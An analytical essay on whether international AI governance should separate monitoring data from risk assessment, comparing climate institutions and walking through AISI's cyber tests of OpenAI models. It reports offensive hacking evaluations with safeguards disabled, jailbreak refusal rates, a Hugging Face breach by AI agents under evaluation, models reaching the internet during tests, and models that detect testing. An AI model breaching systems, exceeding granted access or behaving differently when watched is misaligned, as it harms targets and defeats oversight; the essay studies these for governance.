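# Separating AI Monitoring Data Collection from Scientific Risk Assessment

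## The proposal and the climate institutions it copies

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence need to know how many advanced AI chips exist and who holds them, what the newest models can do under test, and how often AI systems cause harm. They also need an assessment of the risks. One proposal for international AI governance gives these jobs to separate institutions. A data body would collect, check and publish the figures without offering an opinion on risk. An assessment panel of experts would use those figures and other available evidence to judge the risks. The proposal copies the arrangement in climate science, where the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, coordinates the measuring and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the research.

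The proposal separates data collection from risk assessment in the hope that a government or company that dislikes the panel's judgement will challenge the panel and leave the data collection alone. This may achieve little if the panel then gives in.

### Monitoring, assessment and management

A recent test of AI hacking ability shows how collecting monitoring data differs from assessing risk. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published in December 2026, gives the results for three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Monitoring data are regularly collected records of AI systems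 and their effects, and they include test results like this one, counts of computing capacity, and incident reports.

A risk assessment is a judgement, based on the evidence, of how likely and how severe a harm is. A score of twelve out of twelve leaves much of that uncertain. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the score does not show what a member of the public could get the models to do. An assessor would have to estimate how well the safeguards hold, who would try to get round them, and how closely Zero Energy resembles the network of a real hospital or power company.

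OpenAI had already made a judgement of this sort about a then unreleased Astra model, using its own preliminary evaluations. The company rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Test scores alone could not settle the question, because someone had to decide how much doubt was too much.

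Risk management means deciding what to do, which is up to governments or firms. OpenAI, for example, stepped up the testing of its safeguards and security controls. After the December results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin. Another government could accept the same assessment and do less because it tolerates more risk or has other things to spend money on.

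Britain combines measurement and risk assessment in one body, the AI Security Institute, where the same staff can run a test and explain why it matters. The institute has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks.

The better-known separation in risk policy comes later in the process, between assessment and management. Its usual source is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The US Congress ordered that study after disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and other substances had raised doubts about regulators' science. Much current AI work keeps assessment and management separate. Australia's Department of Industry notes in *International AI safety report 2026* that the International AI Safety Report, written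 by a large group of scientists, synthesises evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations. The two-institution proposal adds an earlier separation, between data collection and assessment.

The 1983 study is a reason to be cautious about how much reorganisation can achieve. In his covering letter, the Council's chairman, Frank Press, wrote that the committee recommended no radical changes to the arrangements for assessing risk. The committee had found that the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganising the assessors would not fix. For AI, this is a stronger argument for having a data body than for keeping it separate from the panel.

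### Who measures the climate and who assesses it

WMO owns very little of the equipment behind the climate record. National weather services and many other organisations run the stations, and each member country is responsible for the observations made on its own territory. WMO connects these networks by setting standards for making and documenting observations and by organising the exchange of data between countries. The networks cover weather, rivers and other water, atmospheric chemistry, and snow and ice. The Geneva Internet Platform puts the weather system at more than 10,000 surface stations, plus national radar networks, ocean stations and satellites. A core group of these, the Global Basic Observing Network, had about 8,300 surface stations in September 2023. Large gaps remain in parts of the world where nobody makes the observations or nobody passes them on.

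WMO also sponsors the Global Climate Observing System, established in 1992, together with the UN Environment Programme and two scientific partners. The system is meant to secure the observations needed to answer climate questions, including whether the climate is changing and why.

WMO and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988 to give governments a regular account of the state of climate science. According to the IPCC's *Organization*, it "does not conduct any research nor does it monitor climate related data". Hundreds of volunteer scientists write its reports from published literature, using a defined vocabulary to say how certain each finding is, and thousands more review the drafts. Its 195 member governments elect its leadership and accept its reports in plenary sessions, where they have argued hard over wording. The reports may describe the effects of different policies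 but do not recommend which ones governments should choose.

The two-institution picture leaves out the researchers who work between the weather stations and the IPCC. They correct and combine the raw records and publish papers, which the IPCC then assesses. Much of that material comes from the World Climate Research Programme, which WMO also co-sponsors. A panel on AI that copied the IPCC's method would therefore need both a data body and a research community with access to the data and enough time to publish.

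### An incomplete split

The two climate institutions are also more closely linked than the proposal suggests. WMO co-founded the IPCC and hosts its secretariat at WMO headquarters in Geneva, and the IPCC works under WMO and UN rules. Any country that belongs to the UN or WMO may join the IPCC, so a government that dislikes an IPCC finding will usually also belong to WMO.

WMO also interprets the data it publishes. Its annual climate report, *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026), put 2025 at about 1.43 °C above the 1850–1900 average, the second or third hottest year on record. The accompanying press release, *Earth's climate swings increasingly out of balance* (2026), named greenhouse gases as the driver of the warming and warned of harm lasting hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. A strict data body would not make such judgements about cause and severity. WMO presents the annual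 report as a "consolidated global assessment" that complements the IPCC's work. Two of its observing networks, for the atmosphere and for snow and ice, also include "scientific assessment activities".

The IPCC also handles some data. It has a Data Distribution Centre for the data and scenarios behind its reports, and a task force on national greenhouse gas inventories. It publishes the guidelines that countries follow when they prepare those inventories, so the assessment panel helps write the rules for counting emissions, the most politically sensitive number in the field.

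Climate institutions do separate data collection from assessment, though not completely. The IPCC runs no monitoring stations and keeps no temperature record of its own, so a delegation that gets a sentence softened in an IPCC summary does not change the record.

The separation does not explain everything that goes well at WMO. Countries have a strong reason to share weather observations, whatever they think of the IPCC. Local forecasts depend on readings from around the world, and a country that shares its data gets better forecasts in return. AI monitoring has no obvious equivalent. A company that reports an incident, or a state that declares its chips, gives up information and may get little for it. Countries might have kept sharing their observations under almost any arrangement of panels, so the example is weaker evidence for separation than it first appears.

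### Four ways to divide collection and analysis

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to analyse existing research, not to conduct its own. The next month, the Global Observatory published *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* by Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a researcher at United Nations University who had led research for the UN's earlier advisory body on AI. The article sorts the UN's existing practice by who collects the data, who analyses them, and whether the results describe the world or individual countries.

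| Who collects | Who analyses | Scope | Her examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | United Nations | Global | IPCC, World Bank, the UN disaster risk office |
| United Nations | United Nations | National | The famine-risk scale known as IPC, the INFORM risk index |
| National bodies | National bodies first, then the UN compiles | National and global | World Health Organization on epidemics, the UN's civil aviation and nuclear energy agencies |
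| United Nations | National bodies | National and global | Open data hubs such as the World Bank's climate portal |

Global analysis by the UN uses uniform methods but can miss conditions specific to one country. Country-by-country analysis by the UN addresses that problem but requires a lot of staff and coordination. National self-reporting costs the UN less and draws on local knowledge, but the quality varies, and reports come in late or incomplete. Fournier-Tombs expected the panel to begin with global analysis and add national work later. She also wanted measures that stay comparable from year to year, because without them nobody could tell whether a policy had worked.

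She places the IPCC in the first row, which does not fit the IPCC's own account of itself. The IPCC collects no monitoring data. Mostly national bodies collect the data, and WMO coordinates them. By her own headings, climate science pairs the third row's data collection with the first row's global analysis. The misfit arises because her table treats the "United Nations" as a single actor, so it cannot show a division of labour between two UN bodies, which is what the two-institution proposal is about.

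Fournier-Tombs suggested that an observatory, separate from the panel, could use a defined set of metrics to monitor AI risk in as many countries as possible and give the panel the results for its reports. The two candidates she named were the AI Policy Observatory run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and the AI ethics observatory run by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The observatory would also publish its data so that others could do their own analysis.

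Her observatory would be close to a data body but not quite one, because it would do the work in the table's second row, which includes analysing each country's risk as well as collecting the figures. The open data hubs in the last row fit the description more closely, since they gather and publish data without necessarily evaluating risk. The UN Scientific Panel on AI, meanwhile, has started work without waiting for an observatory. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's first judgement on an incident, a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was evaluating.

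### The case for a single body

The people who first popularized the phrase "an IPCC for AI" wanted one body to both monitor AI and assess its risks. In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). The panel would track which models exist, what they can do and who is deploying them where, give early warning, and evaluate the risks. Suleyman and Schmidt praised the IPCC for doing no research of its own, but gave their panel a long-term monitoring function that the IPCC does not have.

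They did argue for insulating the panel, but from primary research and policy proposals. Staying out of both, they wrote, would let the panel avoid the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role. They did not see data collection as an active role in that sense. Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published a fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Its seven authors included Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The proposal left direct research to national safety institutes. The panel would rely on commonly agreed metrics and help produce them where none existed. It would also protect companies' intellectual property, so that the companies would feel able to share detailed information.

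That summer Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, had proposed giving even more functions to one institution. Their observatory would keep a database of incidents and a registry of important AI systems, gather figures on spending and use, forecast effects on jobs and health care, and publish an annual report. It would also offer governments model laws, which fits poorly with their promise to leave prescription to governments. They had a serious reason for wanting one institution, since they thought the greatest danger was many unconnected efforts, each too weak to matter. They also wanted a body much faster than the IPCC. Every handover between two institutions takes time, and an assessor who also runs the monitoring can ask for a missing measurement directly.

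Instead, by August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) was asking how several initiatives and institutions might work together: a UK-led scientific report, a planned UN report, the OECD and a network of national safety institutes. More recently, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and considered an IPCC-like assessment body for AI. It recognizes the appeal of such a body, but also the difficulty of shielding it from politics without reducing its legitimacy. It gives a separate role to institutions that collect incident reports and usage data.

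### Two claims about separation

The insulation claim is that separating the two institutions protects monitoring from political pressure. A chip count doesn't commit anyone to a policy, so a government has less reason to attack it than to attack a finding that the chips are dangerous. Under separation, the assessment panel publishes such findings with its own staff and budget. Because the panel doesn't keep the monitoring data, it can't alter the figures to suit its conclusions.

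If this is right, a government that loses an argument over the panel's conclusions should keep supplying data. The data body should publish its figures on schedule even when they embarrass a powerful country. Its funding and its list of things to count should survive a change of government in a country that pays for much of its work. People who disagree about the risk should still cite the same numbers.

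The displacement claim is that separating data collection from assessment only moves disputes over interpretation to the assessment panel. The stakes are the same, so whoever would have pressured a single body now pressures the panel. If so, there should be little conflict at the data body and more at the panel, including contested appointments, long disputes over wording, and findings that are weaker in the published text than in the experts' draft.

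Both claims are consistent with a data body that faces little pressure and a panel that faces a lot, so finding that pattern would not favor either one. The insulation claim is wrong if pressure still reaches the data body through its budget, its access or limits on what it may count. The displacement claim fails if the panel faces less pressure than a single body would have, because an agreed record has settled some questions. This is hard to test because there is usually no single body to compare the panel with.

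A lack of conflict over a data body can also mislead, because the body may never have been trusted with data that could hurt anyone. Bodies that handle potentially damaging data are more informative examples. One is the data centre for the nuclear test ban, whose records may point to a banned explosion.

There are reasons to expect more displacement in AI than in climate. Methods for assessing AI risk are young, and Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on which are state of the art, even though the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for state-of-the-art methods. Two honest assessors can reach very different conclusions from the same test result, which leaves considerable room for anyone who wants to influence the conclusion. The panel also cannot simply exclude governments. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke,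 a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a "fragile equilibrium" in bodies of this type. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible.

Displacing the pressure onto the assessment panel might still be worthwhile. If a panel waters down its findings but the underlying data are sound and public, a university or another government can redo the assessment. They would have no reliable data to work from if the pressure had affected data collection instead.

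## Where measurement ends and assessment begins

Splitting the work between two institutions requires deciding where one stops and the other starts. There are seven steps between an instrument reading and a government's decision, and a data body could hand the work over to an assessment panel at several different points.

| Step | What it adds | Carbon dioxide example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | What an instrument, computer log or form captured | Readings at a measuring station |
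| Quality-checked record | Corrections for faults, and a common scale | A global average for the year |
| Detected event | Something in the record that stands out | An unusually large rise in one year |
| Event sorted by a rule | A label from a test fixed in advance | "Largest annual increase on record" |
| Attribution | A finding about who or what caused the event | The shares due to fuel, forests and oceans |
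| Judgement of risk | How likely and how severe the harm is | Expected warming and its effects |
| Decision | What to do about it | An emissions target or a sea wall |

### Carbon dioxide, from air sample to target

The modern record of carbon dioxide dates from 1958, when Charles Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began taking precise readings. More than 100 stations now measure the main greenhouse gases for the WMO's atmospheric network (Tarasova and Oyshi, 2026, *Greenhouse Gas Monitoring at the World Meteorological Organization*). Laboratories must use the same units and reference scales to compare their readings reliably, because the changes they are looking for are tiny compared with the amount of gas already in the air. These measurements put the average carbon dioxide concentration for 2024 at 423.9 parts per million, give or take 0.2.

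The rise from 2023 to 2024 was the largest on record. Applying that label requires a simple rule, comparing each year's increase with all the earlier ones, but no explanation of why the gas increased.

Explaining a rise in carbon dioxide is much harder than measuring it. Land and oceans absorb about half of the carbon dioxide that people emit, but the share varies from year to year. A drought, for example, can make a forest release more carbon than it absorbs. A record rise may therefore come from burning more fuel, from weaker absorption, or from both. Scientists try to separate these causes by inverse modelling, which works backwards from the measured concentrations, using a model of how the air moves, to estimate where the gas came from. Using fifteen years of measurements over the Amazon, scientists estimated that the region released a net 0.37 billion tonnes of carbon a year between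 2010 and 2022. The estimated release rose from 0.31 billion tonnes a year up to 2018 to 0.51 billion afterwards. Two careful teams could get different figures from the same air samples if they used different models of the winds.

WMO now does this work too, through its Integrated Greenhouse Gas Information System, which combines atmospheric measurements with economic and social data to improve emissions estimates for countries and even single facilities. Unlike a remote station's reading alone, such an estimate can contradict the total a government has declared.

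The next step is to judge how much harm the carbon dioxide will do. The 2024 concentration is known to about one part in two thousand, but the warming that would eventually follow from doubling it is far less certain. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Svante Arrhenius, the Swedish scientist who first made the calculation, got 5 to 6 °C in 1896. Even with an exact figure, governments would have to decide how much to spend on avoiding the warming and who should pay.

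A data body can do a step without offering an opinion if two competent people, following the same written instructions with the same record, would reach the same answer. This test is more useful than ending the body's job where the uncertainty gets large, because some raw data are very uncertain and some judgements about risk are easy. Attribution usually fails the test, but sorting events passes when the rule is precise. The data centre for the nuclear test ban relies on screening rules of this sort.

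### What a data body could publish about AI

Computing capacity is the kind of AI data that most resembles a physical measurement. Chip designers know how many chips they sell and cloud companies know how many they run, but neither group publishes a full count. Governments collect some of this data. The US Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips, and the EU requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Outside researchers such as Epoch AI estimate the size of large data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements.

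A data body could publish the number and type of chips at each site, the owner, and the power supply. A national total is harder. The body would have to convert old and new chips into a common unit, and decide whether a cluster in Malaysia that an American company owns and a Chinese company rents counts toward the total for Malaysia, America or China. These are choices, but the body can make them in advance and publish the rules. A count would not establish what the chips are doing, since the same site can be used to train a new model or answer customers' questions. The panel would judge whether the capacity is dangerous.

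**Incident reports** involve judgement much earlier. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is a public database that uses software to find and classify AI incidents in the world's news. It misses events that no journalist covers, so a country with a busy and free press can look more dangerous than one without. Applying the definitions also requires judgement. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury, property damage or a violation of rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

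Classifying an event as an incident requires deciding that AI contributed to the harm, which is attribution, and classifying it as a hazard requires deciding that harm was plausible, which is a small risk assessment. Both judgments are supposed to come after the sorting. A data body could avoid much of this problem by recording what happened, which AI system was running, what harm followed and who made the report, and by publishing any opinion about the cause as the reporter's own. The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework, which lists 29 items of information about an incident and makes seven mandatory, would help with that.

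Companies and regulators hold many of the more serious reports, and much of that material is confidential. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and a California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Even with good access, there would be gaps in the data. Jackson and colleagues found that the public portals that track software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of damage also vary widely between sources. As AI becomes a normal part of hacking, attacks made without AI will become harder to find for comparison.

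British reports from autumn 2026 show why it matters how attacks are attributed to AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency also said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. To turn "a marked rise" into monitoring data, a data body would need the monthly counts and the rule for deciding that AI had assisted an attack.

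Developers, the testing firms they hire, independent evaluators and government institutes hold most test results. Ten of these governments, counting the EU as one, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members run joint tests to improve and compare their methods, but the network cannot force a company to hand over a model.

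For each test, a data body could publish the exact version of the model, the task, the number of attempts and successes, the time and money spent, and the safeguards and tools in place. Publishing these details in a standard form would make results easier to compare. Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues complained that without standard reporting templates they could not compare results across models and organisations. They also worried about developers gaming the tests and about models that can detect when they are being tested.

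A data body should avoid reducing each test to one number. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, an earlier and easier simulated network attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI. A journalist could use these results to write an honest headline about an AI taking over a company network or about it failing seven times out of ten.

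Inferring ability outside the test from a test score requires judgement. Jackson and colleagues describe a gap between what tests measure and what risk models need. Test designers want controlled, reproducible conditions, while assessors want to know what happens when the target defends itself and the attacker adapts.

**Company disclosures** mix all seven steps. In its account of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on its own set of cyber "jailbreaks" (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A data body could reprint both figures with a description of the requests and a note that OpenAI chose them. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI also called the model "better aligned" than its predecessor. That is a conclusion from many tests, and a data body could publish it only as the company's opinion. The OECD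 already takes this approach with companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI.

Some disclosures are incident reports. OpenAI revealed that its models had accessed the public internet during third-party cyber evaluations. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access in one of them, while the testing firm Irregular had meant to keep its evaluations isolated. OpenAI added that the conditions "did not reflect ordinary deployment". A data body could record the events and the settings, but assessors should judge whether they are a warning about ordinary use.

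### One hacking test through all seven steps

AISI's test of OpenAI's models on the Zero Energy network is a good case for following the steps, because AISI published the result, the test's faults and an interpretation together in December 2026. AISI spent five months building the network with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

The raw record is the log of each run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of 12 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the other short, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

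Checking the record required deciding how to count the interrupted run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes success in "every completed run", which makes GPT-6 Astra's score 11 out of 11. Counting the interruption as a failure would make it 11 out of 12. AISI's choice is reasonable, since the fault had nothing to do with the model, but a data body should publish both numbers. The checks also revealed a mistake in the network's setup that gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI kept those runs and disclosed the mistake.

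Detecting and sorting the events was easy because AISI had set one narrow goal, gaining administrator control of the research part of the network, which each run either reached or did not. Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours and $50 cited in many news stories come from GPT-6.2 Astra's single best run.

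Twelve runs is also a small number. A model with a true success rate of 78% on this network would succeed in all twelve runs in about one such series in twenty. The results still show that GPT-6.2 Astra can usually solve Zero Energy, but more runs on the same network would not help much in predicting how it would do on a different one.

The test conditions determine how far the result carries over. Several of them made the task easier than a real attack:

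- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- No security team was watching the network or responding.
- The setup mistake put the models in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold, though they had no login credentials.
- One built-in Windows protection was off because it worked badly with the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

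Other conditions made the task harder, since the models had no internet access and no human guiding them. AISI thinks better supporting software or a bigger budget could improve the results. The small network offered fewer ways in but also less to search. Thesis9 reported that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". They are a minimum for the models' abilities in a setting like this one, but not for what the models could do to a defended company.

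Attribution here means working out how much of the success was due to the models and how much to the setup. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access when it failed, the mistake alone was not enough to solve the network. But the test cannot separate breaking in from moving around once inside. AISI plans to measure the two separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

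AISI then judged that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. In August, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out for Astra. It based that conclusion on expert assessments as well as test results, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By the time it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it had rated the model Critical. Besides the criterion about unknown flaws in many hardened systems, OpenAI has a second criterion for the threshold. A model meets it if, given only a high-level goal, it devises and carries out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. AISI says its test supports the rating under this second criterion.

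That criterion looks like a sorting rule, but two competent people could apply it differently. Zero Energy had many standard defences and an expert design review, so there is a good case for calling it hardened. Someone could accept every log and still answer that a network with nobody defending it, and with a mistake in its setup, does not qualify. "New" is open to the same kind of argument. AISI's conclusion seems to me the better reading, 

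given that nobody had planted a way in and the previous model never found one, but it is still an interpretation and belongs on the panel's side of the line.

Even a "Critical" rating is not a full risk assessment. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model's capabilities are sources of risk, not risks in themselves, because harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves. The NCSC went further than AISI when it wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". In its annual review, the agency had already judged it "highly likely" that AI would increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, according to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). Both statements concern likelihood and harm, and they draw on much more than one test.

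Part of the last step, the decision, came before AISI published anything. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model came out. OpenAI launched it within days, with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help, and kept a more permissive version for approved security users. The NCSC advised organisations after the results came out. It had also reviewed the test's design, so it took part in both the first and last steps. Under the two-institution proposal, a data body would have published the runs and the conditions, and a panel would have handled any use of the word "Critical".

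### What shared data can settle

Suppose that two governments trust the same data body and accept everything it publishes. They may still disagree about the risk because they started from different beliefs. Bayes' rule gives the size of the disagreement:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

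Suppose two governments are assessing the claim that AI will allow criminals to shut down a major hospital network within a year. One starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and the other at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Both then receive a report that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first government's odds become 10 to 99, a probability of 9.2%, and the second's become 10 to 4, a probability of 71.4%.

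| Independent items of evidence, each with a ratio of 10 | Sceptical government | Worried government | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 20% | 19 |
| One | 9.2% | 71.4% | 62 |
| Two | 50.3% | 96.2% | 46 |
| Three | 91.0% | 99.6% | 9 |

The first item of evidence greatly widens the disagreement, even though both governments reason correctly and move in the same direction. They come close to agreement only after the third item. A data body could therefore do excellent work for several years while its members argued more than before, and the arguments would not be a sign that the data were bad.

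The table also assumes that the governments agree on the ratio of 10, which no data body can measure directly. Estimating it is a job for the panel, which has to judge how often a result like the one from Zero Energy would turn up if hospitals were in serious danger, and how often if they were not. Much of the argument would be about this estimate. If the sceptical government thinks the ratio is 2, the first report raises its probability of serious danger only from 1% to 2%.

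The evidence must also be independent. Twelve runs on one simulated network share that network's peculiarities, so they do not count as twelve separate pieces of evidence about networks in general. A newspaper story and a database entry based on it count as one piece. A data body can help, without judging anything, by publishing where each record came from.

Agreement about the probability would still not produce agreement about what to do. A simple rule, familiar from work on the value of weather forecasts, is to act if

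probability > cost of action ÷ loss avoided

A government should act when the certain cost of acting is less than the expected loss from doing nothing, which is the probability of the harm times its size. Protecting hospitals might cost one government $1 billion and avoid a loss of $10 billion, so it should act if the probability is above 10%. Another government with older systems might have to spend $6 billion to avoid the same loss, so it should wait until the probability passes 60%. If both put the probability at 50%, the first should act and the second should wait.

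Conversely, the two governments could sign the same agreement while disagreeing badly about the danger. If both had a threshold of 5%, the first report in the table would be enough for both to act, since their estimates would be 9.2% and 71.4%.

### The influence of whoever chooses the test

The discussion so far has taken the evidence as given. In practice someone chooses what to measure, and that choice can affect the outcome even if nobody hides or alters a result. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed how, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

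The judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses the investigation, including which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but he must report the result truthfully. The judge knows how the investigation works. She acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts the 30 in every 100 who are guilty if the investigation is perfect.

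The prosecutor can win more convictions with a less informative investigation. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. He chooses an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge sees that each of these 60 people is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and she convicts them all. The conviction rate doubles from 30% to 60%. Her reasoning is correct, but she is right in only 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence.

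An AI developer can be in the prosecutor's position, with a regulator in the judge's. If the regulator believes that 30% of new models are safe and approves any model at least as likely to be safe as not, the developer can get 60% of models approved by choosing a test that all the safe models and three in seven of the unsafe ones pass. The highest approval rate the developer can reach is the regulator's prior belief that a model is safe divided by the standard of proof, so a regulator who wants to be 90% sure will approve at most a third of models.

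The judge in the example knows how often the investigation points to an innocent person. A real regulator lacks this advantage, because nobody knows how often a dangerous AI model passes a given safety test. Insurers can check their flood models against records of past floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes AI risk models are meant to anticipate have not happened. A regulator therefore cannot work out the error rate or correct for it. But the prosecutor's advantage depends on being the only investigator, and a judge who could order a second investigation of her own would be much harder to steer.

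The choice of test also matters when nobody is trying to mislead. Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 (15%) and Astra solved 86 (38%). In AISI's results on Zero Energy, Sol never succeeded and Astra succeeded in every completed run. Both sets of figures are accurate, but a government that saw only Irregular's would think that the models had improved a lot, while one that saw only AISI's might think that they had gained an ability they previously lacked.

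A data body that never comments on risk would still have to choose between tests like these, or pay for both. The choice is technical enough to attract little public attention, and a company or government could make the risks look smaller by influencing the list of tests, without changing any results. An assessment panel that can request particular measurements has some of the same influence. Publishing the list and the reasons for it before testing starts would make this influence easier to spot, and letting outsiders run their own tests would make it less effective.

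## How political pressure reaches a body that only collects data

Influencing the list of tests is a discreet way to put pressure on a data body. A government can also cut the body's funding, refuse it access, dismiss its head, narrow its mandate or stop it from publishing. Governments have tried all of these methods on bodies that only count things, with mixed success. If the insulation claim is right, such bodies should face little of this pressure.

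### Money for the carbon dioxide record

The carbon dioxide readings that Charles Keeling began in 1958 come from Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency for weather and oceans, runs the station and has kept a separate record there since 1974. Federal budget cuts stopped Keeling's readings for several months in 1964, according to Kalau (2026), in *Since 1958, instruments high on Mauna Loa have measured the carbon dioxide*. The National Science Foundation, which funds research in the US, helped restart them. Keeling's son Ralph, who now runs the Scripps record his father began, told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025) that the foundation might not be able to help again because it faces cuts too.

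In June 2025 the Trump administration published a 2026 budget request that would have abolished NOAA's research office, which includes the greenhouse gas laboratory. Eos (2025) reported that the request included no funding for climate research. According to Mongabay, all four NOAA observatories that track carbon dioxide would have closed.

Congress refused and kept the research office and its funding for 2026, though it moved some programmes to the National Weather Service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026). But the White House budget office then held back $4.28 million that Congress had approved for the Global Monitoring Laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, which analyses air samples from NOAA's stations around the world. A University of Colorado institute employs about half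 of the laboratory's staff, and on 1 April it told 42 people that it would have to stop paying them in May. The university had covered such gaps before and trusted the government to pay later, but Stephenson (2026) reported that the university no longer felt able to take that risk. The money arrived in mid-April, and the institute withdrew the notices, according to CU Boulder's *University statement on NOAA GML funding* (2026).

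The 2027 budget request again proposed abolishing the research office and ending funding for the station network, including Mauna Loa. NOAA's head, Neil Jacobs, told a House hearing that much of the office's internal research would move elsewhere in the agency and that the cuts would fall mainly on outside research. Members of both parties objected, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing*. A House committee later approved a bill that would keep the office but cut its funding by 2%. The Senate had not introduced its own bill by late July.

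The Mauna Loa station kept measuring through all of this, and its average carbon dioxide reading for August 2026 was 427.55 parts per million. The station has recently suffered more harm from the volcano than from the White House, because an eruption in November 2022 buried more than a mile of the access road and destroyed the power lines. The road reopened in March 2026, and 62 of the station's 91 daily measurement programmes were running by May, according to Big Island Video News' *Mauna Loa Observatory road restored 3 years after lava flow* (2026).

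The station's support office in Hilo also seems to have survived. Aloha State Daily's *Hawai‘i lawmakers commemorate Mauna Loa Observatory as lease expiration looms* (2025) reported that the administration had planned to cancel the office's lease, which cost $164,391 a year and was due to expire on 31 August 2025. NOAA's web page *Mauna Loa Baseline Observatory*, updated after the road reopened, still lists a Hilo address and a staff of eight.

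The federal government decommissioned a deepwater sensor system that scientists in Alaska wanted to keep (Dobbyn, 2026, *Alaskans Reel From the Loss of National Science Foundation Ocean-Monitoring Instruments*). Ocean readings missed one year can't be taken later, whereas an assessment panel that loses its funding for a year can still publish its report a year late.

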